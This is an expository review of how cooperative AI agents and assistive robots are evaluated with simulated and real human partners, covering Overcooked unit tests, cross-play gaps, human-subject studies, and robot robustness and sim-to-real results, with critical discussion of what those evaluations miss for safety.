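Averages can also hide rare failures. Suppose people do something that breaks an agent in one game out of 1,000. A trial of 100 games has about a 10% chance of including such a game, but if people play a million games with the released agent, it will fail about 1,000 times. Programmers have a similar problem with code that works on almost every input, so they write unit tests, which are small checks on specific cases where they know the right answer.

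Knott, Carroll and colleagues brought this practice to cooperative agents in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They had first tried measuring robustness with human partners, but people's play varied so much that a clear result would have required a huge number of games. They wrote three kinds of test for Overcooked:

- **State robustness:** the situation is unusual, but the right action is roughly the same for any partner. For example, someone has left a finished soup on a counter, and the agent should deliver it.
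- **Agent robustness:** the right action depends on what the partner is doing now. For example, the agent is blocking its partner's path and should move out of the way.
- **Agent robustness with memory:** the agent has to notice what its partner has been doing over time. For example, the partner has stopped moving, perhaps because the person has left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's work.

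Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because small changes can alter what a trained network does. The researchers ran the tests 50 times and recorded how often the agent did the right thing within a time limit. To find more cases, they watched trained agents play and also played with them in deliberately strange ways.

To check the tests, the researchers ran them on a hand-built model of a human player that plans its tasks and takes its partner's actions into account. It scored 86% on state robustness, 95% on agent robustness and 75% on the tests meant to require memory. The model had almost no memory, so an agent can evidently pass many of the memory tests without it. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% overall.

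The most useful experiment started training episodes from situations in recorded human games. Agents normally start every game from the same position and may never see most of the situations that people create. The researchers measured robustness with the unit tests, and average reward with 20 partners kept out of training, half of them clones and half hand-built models. The varied starts improved nearly all the unit test results. Average reward with the 20 partners stayed the same for agents that had trained with clones and fell for agents that had trained with hand-built models. A developer who looked only at average reward would have had no reason to keep the change in the first case and would have rejected it in the second.

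Passing every test wouldn't prove an agent safe, because nobody can list all the situations that matter. The test of whether an agent moves out of its partner's way is the closest to a safety requirement. A stricter version would also count any collisions before the agent moved. The researchers left out situations where the right action was debatable, though it is often debatable who should go first when two people meet in a doorway.

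A later paper, *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), covers some of those cases. It extends Overcooked to 22 kitchens and includes situations, designed by human experts, in which two cooks' paths conflict. In some the agent should give way, in others its partner should, and in the rest either can.

Other researchers search for difficult cases automatically. Some look for natural human movements that make a robot fail. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents a method that looks for starting situations where agents trained together give different estimates of the total reward the team can still earn. The agents share that reward, so if one estimates 100 and the other 20, at least one must be wrong. The method runs the simulation only from starting situations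 where the estimates differ widely. In most of the configurations tested, across four simulated tasks, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search without the filter.

Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure when its return is unusually low, so a collision counts only through its penalty in the reward. They note that a developer could use an explicit list of unsafe events instead. A harder problem is that two agents can make the same wrong prediction about how an encounter with an unfamiliar partner will go. Two robots trained to pass each other on the right would both predict success in a corridor, so the method would skip that situation, even though it is dangerous with a person who keeps left.

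### Unfamiliar states in Overcooked

Gessler and colleagues changed the cat-or-dog guessing game to show that a cross-play gap doesn't require clashing conventions. In their version, Alice presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb, and there are twice as many bulbs as buttons. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, so Bob can work out the answer from any bulb. Self-play agents still failed with new partners because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

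The researchers then tested how much of the gap in Overcooked has the same cause. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten by self-play with varied starting states. For the second group, they paired the agents with each other, saved every tenth state from the resulting games, and started new self-play episodes from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this ten times during training. The agents never learned while playing with each other, so they couldn't develop shared conventions that way. The average returns were:

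| Kitchen | Ordinary: with copies | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: with copies | Varied starts: cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination because most failures between agents in the game come from unfamiliar states rather than clashing conventions.

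If they are right, much of the Overcooked literature needs re-examining. A method may do well with unfamiliar partners just because its agents have encountered more situations in the kitchen, without learning how to adapt to a partner. Varied populations, erratic clones, blocked states and changing layouts all expose an agent to more situations. An improvement in Overcooked may then be weak evidence of improvement on tasks where people follow different conventions, such as which side to pass on.

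Unfamiliar situations and clashing conventions also create different dangers. Gessler and colleagues played in Cramped Room with agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. When the researchers left plates on several counters, the agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. In a game, the agents just deliver less soup, but a car that stops in a busy lane because it doesn't recognize the situation could cause an accident. A clash of conventions is more likely to make the agent run into someone. A cross-play gap may reveal little about agents getting stuck, since Gessler and colleagues' own agents had a gap of only 2 points in that kitchen. The comparison is loose, though, because those weren't the agents that got stuck.

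The evidence for the conclusion is strong in Forced Coordination, where varied starts cut the gap from 61 points to 8. It is weaker in Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remained. The gap stayed large partly because the agents also got better at playing with their copies. Their cross-play score more than doubled, to 198, which is close to what ordinary agents score with copies of themselves. But the remaining gap could well reflect real differences in which way the agents walk around the ring. The varied starts also came from games among the same ten agents that were later paired in the test, so these partners were more familiar than complete strangers would have been.

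The size of the gap for ordinary self-play agents is also uncertain. Kang and colleagues trained such agents from ten seeds and found a gap of 66 points in Cramped Room and 190 in Forced Coordination, while Gessler and colleagues found gaps of 2 and 61. Wolski and colleagues found that different versions of the code gave similar results for other-play in Yokai, but this evidently doesn't extend to self-play in Overcooked.

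Conventions can clash even when every player sees the whole state. Nothing is hidden in Kang and colleagues' game with four destinations, yet ordinary self-play agents did very badly in cross-play. This is consistent with Gessler and colleagues' view. They argue that players who see the whole state can replan at every step, and fail only if their immediate choices are incompatible. In a kitchen, incompatible choices usually delay the players by a second or two, but two cars that swerve to the same side collide before they can replan.

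OvercookedV2 gives the cooks different information to make conventions matter more. In one layout, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and that cook can press a button to show it to the other for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the counter. They averaged 154 with copies of themselves and −55 in cross-play, where they often delivered the wrong dish. Training from varied starting states raised the cross-play score only to −17, so unfamiliar states can't explain most of the failure here.

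Language models have since mostly solved this problem when paired with each other. Chirra and colleagues asked four models to write policies as computer programs that would cooperate with independently written programs. In the same layout, programs from separate runs of the same model averaged 129 to 137 together, and programs by different models were also largely compatible. The researchers warn that results like these are not evidence of safe coordination with people.

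### When the test resembles the training

Chirra and colleagues note that knowledge from the models' shared training data may help their programs match. One of the models, Claude Fable 5.1, also wrote alternative partners to test its programs with. This is sensible, but if the model fails to account for some kind of human behavior when writing a policy, it may well leave that behavior out of the test partners too.

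Knott and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Agents that trained with a mixture of clones and hand-built models earned a higher average reward in validation than agents that trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on the unit tests. The researchers think this is probably because the validation partners were also a mixture of clones and hand-built models. ZSC-Eval may similarly favor one of the five methods it ranked, which trains agents with partners that have hidden preferences, much like ZSC-Eval's own test partners. The Hanabi proxies used for evaluation also come from the same kind of human games as some of the agents being tested.

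Keeping the test partners separate from the training partners doesn't solve this if both leave out the same behavior. For example, the robot learned to go first at a doorway because its training proxy yielded 98% of the time. If its developers test it with a second proxy, built from other recordings of the same group of people, that yields 97% of the time, they will predict 3 collisions in 100 encounters. That is close enough to the 2 expected from training to seem reassuring. But if the people who meet the robot yield only 80% of the time, there will be 20 collisions. Running more simulated encounters would only make the developers more confident in the figure of 3.

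## Experiments with people in cooperative games

The most direct way to check results from simulated partners is to have real people play with the same agents. Several teams have done this, nearly always in Overcooked or a similar game. The method that scored highest with simulated partners usually scored highest with people too, but the ranking of the other methods was less consistent between the two. Few teams counted anything resembling a safety event.

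### The same agents with proxies and with people

Kang and colleagues' study of State-Blocked Coordination, which trains agents with handicapped partners, includes one of the broadest comparisons of training methods. Each of the 40 participants played 35 one-minute games, one in each of the five standard kitchens with an agent from each of seven methods. The other six methods were self-play; fictitious co-play; GAMMA; Jha and colleagues' training across many kitchens; MEP, which trains an agent with a population rewarded for being varied; and E3T, which trains an agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random. Participants didn't know which method had produced their partner. The same agents also played with clones built from Carroll and colleagues' recordings. State-Blocked Coordination scored highest in all five kitchens, both with the clones and with people.

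The ranking below first place changed more with people. Kang and colleagues show the scores with people only in charts, but for six of the methods they list how often certain actions happened in those games. E3T and MEP had the lowest average cross-play returns of the six, 126 and 108, but the second and third most deliveries with people, 2.6 and 2.1 per game. Fictitious co-play had the second-highest cross-play return, 224, but only 1.4 deliveries per game with people, about half of State-Blocked Coordination's 2.9.

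Across the six methods, the rank correlation between cross-play return and deliveries with people is close to zero. It rises to about 0.5 if the cross-play average leaves out Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play agents from different training runs already work together almost perfectly. The delivery counts may cover only the agent's own deliveries, since MEP agents received items nearly twice as often as they passed them. This evidence is weak, but it gives little reason to trust cross-play to rank methods below first place.

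State-Blocked Coordination also had the fewest collisions with people per delivery (p < 0.01). Kang and colleagues counted a collision whenever a player tried to move but couldn't because the other player was in the way. In one game they describe, a person passed an ingredient to a self-play agent, which ran into the person and carried on working alone.

Dividing collisions by deliveries favors fast agents, though. Games with State-Blocked Coordination agents had roughly 2.9 deliveries and games with self-play agents roughly 1.2, so a State-Blocked Coordination agent could bump into people 2.4 times as often and still have the same ratio. The ratio also counts both agents walking into people and people walking into stationary agents, which are different hazards for a robot. A person who holds down an arrow key behind a slow agent could add several collisions in a second.

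Jha and colleagues' method had the fewest collisions in their own study with people, but here it had a worse ratio than State-Blocked Coordination. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Kang and colleagues list only five training kitchens for their version of the method, far fewer than the original agent trained in.

Zhang and colleagues published their comparison of Cross-Environment Co-Play with five other methods in November 2026. They recruited 73 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and assigned each to one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one 200-step game with an agent from each of the six methods. The agents also played with clones in all five standard kitchens. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average return with both kinds of partner. This is impressive because its agents had never trained in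 the standard kitchens, while four of the five competing methods had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. The clones were a narrow sample of human play, though, because each test clone was built from five recorded games, or three for Forced Coordination.

People also rated the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent as less frustrating than the others and less often in their way. These ratings are the closest the study comes to a safety measure. Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent predicted people's next movements better than chance. Its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, perhaps because skilled players are easier to predict. If so, the agent is worst at predicting the clumsy or confused people who may be most at risk. In Cramped Room, one agent tended to move away from partners early in training. This might reduce that risk, but the researchers show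 the behavior only with simulated partners.

Collisions may be more likely when the players can't always see each other. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a burrito-making game where each player sees only a small area around their own character. Their method, PIP, estimates where the partner is and what they will do next. In simulation, the agents worked with 12 partners per kitchen that were trained to favor or avoid particular jobs, such as washing plates. In the human study, 66 people each played a two-minute game with each of three agents (PIP, GOAT and GAMMA), in random order.

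People averaged 476 points with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA. With simulated partners, the same methods averaged 249, 166 and 163 in the kitchen where scores were highest. The simulated tests therefore put the methods in the right order but underestimated their scores with people by about half. The simulated partners were probably harder to work with, since their training penalized some of them for doing essential jobs.

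The burrito game could also have provided a safety measure. Food left on the heat too long burns and starts a fire, and all participants learned in the tutorial how to put one out. Counting the fires in each game would have shown whether the faster teams were also more careless, but Yang and colleagues compare the agents by score, preference and survey answers.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested an agent called GOAT with a clone standing in for a human partner, and then with people. With the clone, GOAT scored significantly higher than four baselines in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-Strategy Counter. In the second, cooks can choose between two ingredients. Forty people then played with GOAT and five baselines. GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method in Multi-Strategy Counter, but in Counter Circuit its score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA (p = 0.35) or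 MEP (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three agents were already close to the best possible score in Counter Circuit. If they are right, testing with the clone exaggerated the differences between the agents there.

The statistical significance of the study's results also seems overstated. One comparison has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which isn't realistic for 40 people who each played one game with each agent. The test probably treated many observations from the same game as independent. A lead of 38% is still large enough to take seriously.

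*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared TALENTS, an agent that keeps revising its guess about its partner's strategy, with GAMMA and with a plain best response to a population. In simulation, TALENTS scored highest in three of four kitchens, whichever population the agents had trained with. The plain best response won in Forced Coordination, by 79 points to 57 in one version of the test. The researchers suggest that TALENTS practised with too many ineffective partners to learn the task well in that kitchen, where neither cook can score alone.

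The researchers then recruited 119 people, who each played a four-minute round with each of the three agents in one of three kitchens, including Forced Coordination. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both baselines overall. That test combines the kitchens, so the plain best-response agent may have kept its lead in Forced Coordination.

Strouse and colleagues set the pattern for these studies in 2021, when they had 114 people play with agents trained by fictitious co-play and by three other methods: self-play, training together in a population, and training with a clone of human play. The fictitious co-play agent scored highest with both simulated partners and people, and people preferred it to all the others. GOAT has since scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play with people in both kitchen layouts that Chaudhary and colleagues tested.

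| Method | People and task | Result with simulated partners | Result with people | Did the order hold? | Safety-related measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious co-play (2021) | 114, Overcooked | First of four | First of four | Yes, for first place | None; preferences only |
| GOAT (2025) | 40, two Overcooked kitchens | First of five in both | First of six in one; level with two baselines in the other | In one kitchen | None; ratings of frustration |
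| TALENTS (2025) | 119, three kitchens in a timed version of Overcooked | First of three in three of four kitchens | First of three overall | Yes, overall | None; ratings of trust |
| State-Blocked Coordination (May 2026) | 40, five Overcooked kitchens | First of seven in all five | First of seven in all five | Yes, for first place | Collisions per delivery, with people only |
| PIP (October 2026) | 66, burrito game with a limited view | PIP 249, GOAT 166, GAMMA 163 in the highest-scoring kitchen | PIP 476, GOAT 370, GAMMA 356 | Yes | None; ratings of predictability |
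| Cross-Environment Co-Play (November 2026) | 73, two Overcooked kitchens | First on average over five kitchens | First of six over two kitchens | Yes, for first place | Ratings of how often the agent got in the way |

### What the score leaves out

In many Overcooked kitchens, one cook can make every soup alone. If the agent stands idle, its human partner can work harder and still get a good score, which makes the agent look like a competent teammate. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how much the two players rely on each other separately from the score.

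They describe actions in STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. Each action a has a set of facts that must be true beforehand, pre(a), and a set of facts that it makes true, add(a). An action by player j and a later action by player i are interdependent if

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ),

which means that everything the first action makes true is something the second action needs. For example, when a person puts an onion on the counter, "onion on counter" becomes true, and the agent needs that to be true before it can pick the onion up.

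An interdependence is constructive if the object also ends up as part of the finished task and isn't just passed back and forth. An onion that never gets into a soup doesn't count, and neither does one that the agent hands straight back. Suppose a team has to make three soups with three onions each. The team has no constructive interdependencies if the person does everything, and nine if the person passes every onion to the agent over the counter. The team earns the same reward in both cases if it serves all three soups in time.

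Biswas and colleagues paired four existing kinds of agent, including fictitious co-play and MEP, with learned models of people and with human participants. Interdependence was consistently low, and teams that earned higher rewards weren't necessarily more interdependent. The researchers also counted how often a partner started an exchange, for instance by putting down an onion, and how often the agent ignored it. The agents often failed to adapt to partners who were trying to cooperate. In early experiments, rewarding agents for constructive interdependence during training increased it without lowering their task performance.

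Action counts from Kang and colleagues' games with people also suggest that higher scores don't necessarily mean more cooperation. E3T had more deliveries per game than MEP (2.6 compared with 2.1), but E3T agents received far fewer items from their partners (0.7 per game compared with 1.9).

More interdependence isn't always safer. A team that depends on passing onions may stall if one player stops, and handing things over to a physical robot, or taking them from it, could bring the robot and the person close together. Measuring interdependence is more useful for interpreting collision counts. An agent that stays in a corner may have very few collisions because it does no work, and a complete lack of interdependence would at least be a reason to suspect this. However, the measure tracks objects such as onions, so it doesn't count cooperation that prevents collisions, such as one cook stepping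 aside to let the other pass.

Scores also don't measure whether people want to work with an agent. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 Hanabi experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, people preferred the rule-based agent to the learned one but didn't score detectably higher with it. They didn't know which agent was which, so a general dislike of machine learning can't explain their preference. The experiment had only 29 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference in score.

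People's preferences may affect safety by changing how they act with an agent. A Hanabi player who can't tell what an agent's hints mean may start ignoring them, or may misread one and play the wrong card. In Yang and colleagues' study, 48 of the 66 participants ranked PIP first, and it also had the highest score. Of the other two agents, GOAT scored about 15 points more than GAMMA, but its average ratings were lower in all six survey categories, including predictability, at 3.1 out of 7 compared with 3.3. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test them.

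### People learn, compensate and give up

People get better with practice, so most of these studies vary the order in which participants meet the agents. This keeps the comparison between methods fair, but the average score still mostly reflects people who have already had a lot of practice. In Kang and colleagues' study, each participant played 35 games, so only 40 of the 1,400 games were a participant's first, or about six for each method. Those first games are the most relevant for a robot that meets strangers in a corridor. Reporting collisions by game number would show how much of an agent's safety depends on people having learned to avoid it.

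People also do more when their partner does less. Suppose a clone makes two soups per game whatever its partner does. Its team makes three soups with a weak agent that makes one, and five with a strong agent that makes three. A person might also make two soups with the strong agent, but notice that the weak one is slow and make four. Both teams would then finish with five soups. Compensation like this may partly explain why GOAT's lead disappeared in Counter Circuit.

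Performance pay can give people more reason to make up for a weak partner. Li and colleagues paid participants $7 plus up to $3 depending on performance. Making up for the agent could also hide a safety problem. If a person keeps jumping out of an agent's way, the collision count stays low and only the person's effort increases.

Studies tend to exclude people who give up. Li and colleagues removed games with inactive participants, as well as survey answers from people who failed attention checks. Judging by their test statistics, the analysis of scores covers 86 of the 119 people, and the analysis of trust ratings covers 64. Some of these cases would be worth keeping in a safety study, as would some of the games that Carroll and colleagues excluded, because a person who stops moving in the middle of the kitchen is a good test of whether the agent can avoid collisions.

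Li and colleagues tested how agents cope with a sudden change of partner, but only in simulation. Halfway through a game, they replaced the agent's partner with one that had different preferences. TALENTS keeps some probability on every partner type it has learned, so it could revise its estimate. A version built on the assumption that the partner would stay the same failed to update and scored lower in the second half. People who get tired or lose interest may change more gradually, and may end up behaving unlike any type the agent has learned.

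### Who ran the tests and who took part

In all six studies in the table, the researchers had developed the winning method themselves. Their results may well be right, but developers know how to tune their own method and have less reason to spend time improving the others. Kang and colleagues chose two of State-Blocked Coordination's settings separately for each kitchen. The MEP agents they trained for comparison averaged 40 points with copies of themselves in Asymmetric Advantages, where ordinary self-play agents averaged 500. MEP was designed to improve on self-play, so it would probably have scored much higher if it had been well tuned.

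The results for GAMMA also vary between studies. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, GAMMA had the best results with people of any method before GOAT, and GOAT did not detectably beat it in Counter Circuit. In Kang and colleagues' study, GAMMA made no more deliveries per game with people than fictitious co-play did. The kitchens, training settings and participants all differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Biswas and colleagues, who tested other teams' methods, reached a less favorable conclusion about the agents, but they used their own measure.

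Several of the studies recruited people online. Zhang and colleagues' participants were between 19 and 72 years old, with a median age of 28.5. All of them had agreed to take part, completed a tutorial and knew that they were playing with an AI agent. A child who runs past a delivery robot is outside that age range and has not agreed to interact with the robot, been taught how to do so or been told that an AI controls it. The samples are also too small to detect rare failures. Even with 200 games per method, Kang and colleagues would have had only an 18% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 games.

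The conditions of play can also make agents easier for people to play with. Li and colleagues' game runs at ten steps per second, but people take only three or four actions per second, so the researchers slowed the agents down to match. They note that this may have made it harder for the agents to plan ahead. It probably also gave people more time to get out of the way, so a collision rate measured under these conditions might underestimate how often an agent running at full speed would collide with people.

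Nobody gets hurt in these games, and a player who bumps into the agent loses only a fraction of a second, so players have little reason to look before moving. People would probably be more careful around a heavy machine, which would reduce collisions. But they might also flinch, freeze or refuse to go near it, and an agent trained only with simulated cooks may never have had a partner who reacted in these ways.

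## Robots and cars around real people

A robot that bathes or dresses someone has to touch them, so a mistake that would lose a few points in a kitchen game could injure them. Developers have good reason to look for such mistakes in simulation first. Fewer studies have gone on to test the same robots with real people, and most of those counted completed tasks rather than injuries or unwanted contact.

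### Searching for human movements that make a robot fail

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) presents RIGID, a method that searches for ordinary-looking human movements that make a robot fail. In the test case, a simulated robot arm mounted on a chair scratches an itch on the seated person's arm. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot and the person are both rewarded when the robot scratches the right spot and penalized when it touches the person anywhere else.

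The researchers first trained a simulated human and a robot together. They then froze the human's policy, π_H, and trained a new robot policy, π_R, to assist it. This robot succeeded almost every time. Next they replaced the human with an adversary π′ that tries to lower the robot's reward while still moving like the original human:

max over π′ of −J(π_R, π′) − λ D(π′ ‖ π_H).

D measures how much the adversary's movements differ from the original human's. A second network, called a discriminator, estimates D by learning to distinguish the adversary's movements from the original human's, which were recorded in 40 episodes totaling about 10 minutes.

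The weight λ sets how the adversary trades off harm against human-like motion. Suppose one movement lowers the robot's return by 100 points and has a D of 50, while a subtler one lowers it by 60 and has a D of 10. With λ = 0.5, the first movement scores 75 and the second 55, so the adversary picks the first. With λ = 2, they score 0 and 40, so it picks the second. At λ = 0, the adversary picks whatever lowers the robot's return most, and at a very high λ it copies the original human.

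RIGID uses a range of λ values because nobody knows in advance how strange a person's movements might get. For each robot, He and colleagues trained 54 adversaries with λ between 0.00001 and 10, concentrating on the range where the adversaries' behavior changed most abruptly. They plotted each adversary's naturalness on the horizontal axis and the harm it does to the robot's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the vertical axis. Naturalness is how often the discriminator classifies the adversary as the original human. The frontier joins the adversaries that no other adversary beats on both naturalness and harm.

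The area under the frontier summarizes it in one number:

A = ∫₀¹ h(n) dn,

where h(n) is the frontier's height at naturalness n. A smaller area generally means a more robust robot, but two robots with the same area can carry different risks. If one fails completely with any human whose naturalness is below 0.4 and works perfectly above that, its area is 0.4. If another suffers harm of 0.4 at every level of naturalness, its area is also 0.4, but it can fail with people who move quite normally. He and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve for this reason.

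For the ordinary robot, they found many failures at naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8, including some where the robot hit the simulated person's head. They also compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With one simulated human | 0.630 | 100% |
| With three simulated humans | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns to recognize different human behaviors | 0.668 | 95% |
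| With one simulated human, then also with RIGID's adversaries | 0.473 | 100% |

The study's text describes both existing robustness methods as better than ordinary training, but by these figures PALM was slightly worse. Training with RIGID's adversaries helped most, although it was scored with the same kind of search that produced the training examples.

### Comparing the frontier with real users

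He and colleagues then had people take the simulated human's place in virtual reality, using a headset and hand controllers. Eight novices watched a few successful episodes and then let the robot assist them. One of the researchers also took part and tried to make the robot collide. The novices and the researcher interacted with two robot policies, each with its own frontier.

For each movement that people produced, including the expert's, RIGID had found one that was at least as natural and more harmful, so no person's point landed above the frontier. In a separate test, 15 novices compared users' movements with adversaries' movements that had similar naturalness scores, and didn't find either much closer to the original human's. Five other people watched pairs of episodes that were about equally natural and rated the ones with higher harm scores as more dangerous.

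This is good evidence that an automatic search finds failures that a few people would miss. He and colleagues also suggest that the frontier predicts how a robot will do once deployed, but the evidence for that is much weaker and comes from only two policies. The policy with the smaller area was predicted to be harder to break, and the expert agreed that it was. With the other policy, the expert reported, just extending an arm could send the robot into an unstable spin.

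The frontier also doesn't show how often movements occur. A natural movement that makes the robot fail might occur in one session out of ten or one in a million, so the area can't be converted into a collision rate or a transfer gap. "Natural" here means similar to one simulated human. A real person with a tremor might score as very unnatural, and a developer who ignored the unnatural end of the curve would overlook that person. The discriminator scores each posture separately, so it can't detect unusually sudden movements.

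GOAT, the Overcooked method that searches for difficult but cooperative partners, came later and also keeps its adversary within a range of plausible behavior. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead writes disruptive people into the test. Each simulated person is an instructor who gestures, a collaborator who shares the task, or an intruder who interferes with it. The intruder follows a schedule fixed in advance, so every robot faces the same disruptions, whereas RIGID looks for the weaknesses of one particular robot.

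The best robot policy completed 50% of the collaborator tasks with a perfect safety score of 1. With intruders, each of the three policies completed only 10%, and their safety scores fell to between 0.72 and 0.74. They often continued with the original plan after the person interfered, and came too close. Liu and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm on three tasks. It succeeded in 3 of 30 trials after training on real demonstrations alone, and in 13 of 30 after training in simulation first. The trials measured only task success, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation.

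### Bathing, scratching and handing things over

Some robots trained entirely with simulated people have later touched real people. *GenPHRI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written request, such as scratching someone's forearm, into a simulated room with a person and a robot. AI agents design each part of the scene, and other agents check it and send it back for correction. For each of two tasks, the researchers trained a robot policy on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with 100 different human bodies. They then ran the policies on a real robot with 12 participants, without further training.

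In the bathing task, the robot wiped the person's back and the backs of their legs with a towel, and its score was the share of 15 Velcro squares it removed. In the scratching task, it made three passes along the forearm, and its score was the share of five markers it touched. In one version, the person moved their arm once during the second pass.

| Task | Simulated people | Real people | Return gap |
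| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bathing | 86% | 80% | −6 points |
| Scratching | 92% | 79% | −13 points |
| Scratching, arm moves | 92% | 63% | −29 points |

The first two gaps are modest, and differences in scoring may explain part of them. In simulation, a target counted as done when the tool passed within 2 cm of it, but with a real person the target had to come off or be touched. A robot that hovered 1 cm above the skin would therefore have succeeded only in simulation.

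The scoring rule was the same for both versions of the scratching task, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap more than doubled when people moved. The simulated arm moved 2 to 3 cm, while participants chose how far to move. The policy had also trained only with simulated people who kept still, although the simulator can make them move. This is a small, physical example of a proxy that leaves out something people do. The simulated test did include movement, but the score stayed at 92%, so it didn't reveal the problem.

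None of these scores measures safety, since a robot could remove every Velcro square while pressing painfully hard. The study's safety-related measures all come from simulation. The system rejects any plan in which the robot touches the person at 5 cm per second or faster. The robot strayed more than 2 cm from its planned path in 4% of runs without the agent that coordinates the design stages, and in none with it. The researchers did not count unsafe contacts with the participants, and the policies had no force sensing to detect them.

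For safety reasons, Wang and colleagues didn't use a quicker method to scratch anyone. This method estimates the person's body from a single photo and then follows a fixed path. In test images, it had misjudged the position of the forearm by 6 to 16 cm. When it places the forearm too far back, the robot tries to push its tool through the real arm. The researchers did use the method for bathing, where it removed only 39% of the squares.

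Real people can also be easier to work with than simulated ones. In *MobileH2R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a wheeled robot to take objects from people's hands, using synthetic scenes and no real demonstrations. After training on 10,000 of these scenes, it succeeded in about 64% of simple handovers in simulation and 53% of complex ones, where the person might be running or going downstairs. In real trials designed to resemble these, it succeeded in 24 of 30 simple handovers (80%) and 19 of 30 complex ones (63%). With so few trials, the improvement could be chance. Real people may also have helped by moving the object toward the gripper, whereas a simulated person stops moving once they have held the object out.

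In MobileH2R's simulated tests, which did count contact with people, the robot touched the simulated person in 10.9% of handovers. When its training demonstrations avoided the person's current position but not their predicted one, contact rose to 16.1%. When the demonstrations no longer had to end with the robot in front of the person, it rose to 19.8%. Simple precautions in training evidently reduce contact, at least with simulated people. The real results can't confirm this because they don't count contact separately. If the real trials used the same definition of success as the simulated ones, a handover could fail through contact, a dropped object or lack of time, so anywhere from none to all of the 11 failures in the complex setting could have involved contact.

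### Learning from recordings with a person present

A developer can avoid simulated partners by training robots on recordings of robots working next to real people. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 164 hours of such recordings, in which one person operated a two-armed robot by remote control while another worked at the same table. Robots trained on these recordings succeeded more often around people than robots trained on recordings of the same tasks with nobody else present. The largest gains came in tasks where the person and the robot repeatedly reached into the same space. Any collision made a trial a failure, so the success rates partly measure safety.

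Training recordings can easily teach a robot the wrong habit. In an early version of the recordings, operators paused the robot when someone approached, and the robot trained on them frequently collided with people. After the researchers told operators to pull the arms back instead, the trained robot learned to move out of the way. The timing of pointing gestures in the recordings also affected what the robot learned. When the person always pointed at an object immediately, the robot learned to start without waiting for the gesture. When the recorded delays varied up to 30 seconds, it learned to wait as long as four minutes.

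Both versions had real partners in their training data, so real partners alone are not enough. The data also has to contain the behavior that keeps people safe. The same operator took part in all 20 trials of each condition and followed a written protocol that fixed, for instance, the order in which to pick up objects, so the tests did not cover strangers acting freely.

### Refitting the model of the person

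Recordings made before a robot exists can't show how people behave around it, but nobody wants to put people next to an untrained robot to find out. Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, dealt with this problem in cooperative table tennis, where a robot arm and a person try to keep a rally going. Their method alternates between simulation and real play:

1. A person hits balls across the table while the robot does nothing. These hits form the first dataset, D₀.
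2. The researchers fit a simple model of the player, M₀, to the data.
3. The robot trains in simulation by returning balls drawn from this model.
4. The robot continues training in real rallies with the same person, and the person's new hits join the data to make D₁.
5. The researchers fit a new model, M₁, to D₁, and the robot goes back to simulation.

Training went through three rounds of simulation and real play. The model of the player consists of 16 numbers, the lowest and highest values for where a ball starts, how fast it travels in each direction and where it lands. For example, if a player's shots cross the table at 4 to 6 meters per second when the robot is still, but some travel at only 3 in a rally with the moving robot, the next model covers 3 to 6. The simulated balls then include those slower shots.

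The model changed much less between the second and third rounds than between the first and second, which suggests that it was stabilizing. The finished robots averaged 22 hits per rally, with a best of 150. Abeyruwan and colleagues compared them with robots that had the same amount of real practice but only one model of the player. Refitting the model lengthened rallies by about 70% for two beginners and about 175% for two intermediate players. For the one advanced player, the robot with a single model did far better. The researchers suspect that the refitted robot had learned to play fast topspin shots, which the player returned even faster, and the simulation didn't include spin.

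The researchers gave another robot the improved model of the player from the start and only 35% of the real practice. With beginners and intermediate players, it did about as well as the robot that had gone through all the rounds, so most of the benefit probably came from the better model, not from switching back and forth. The refitted robots also did better with players they hadn't trained with, keeping about 70% of their performance, compared with 30% for the robots with a single model.

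These results come from five players, four of whom co-wrote the study, and each needed about 20 hours. Some of the improvement could also come from the players learning, although they tested the robots at the end without knowing which was which.

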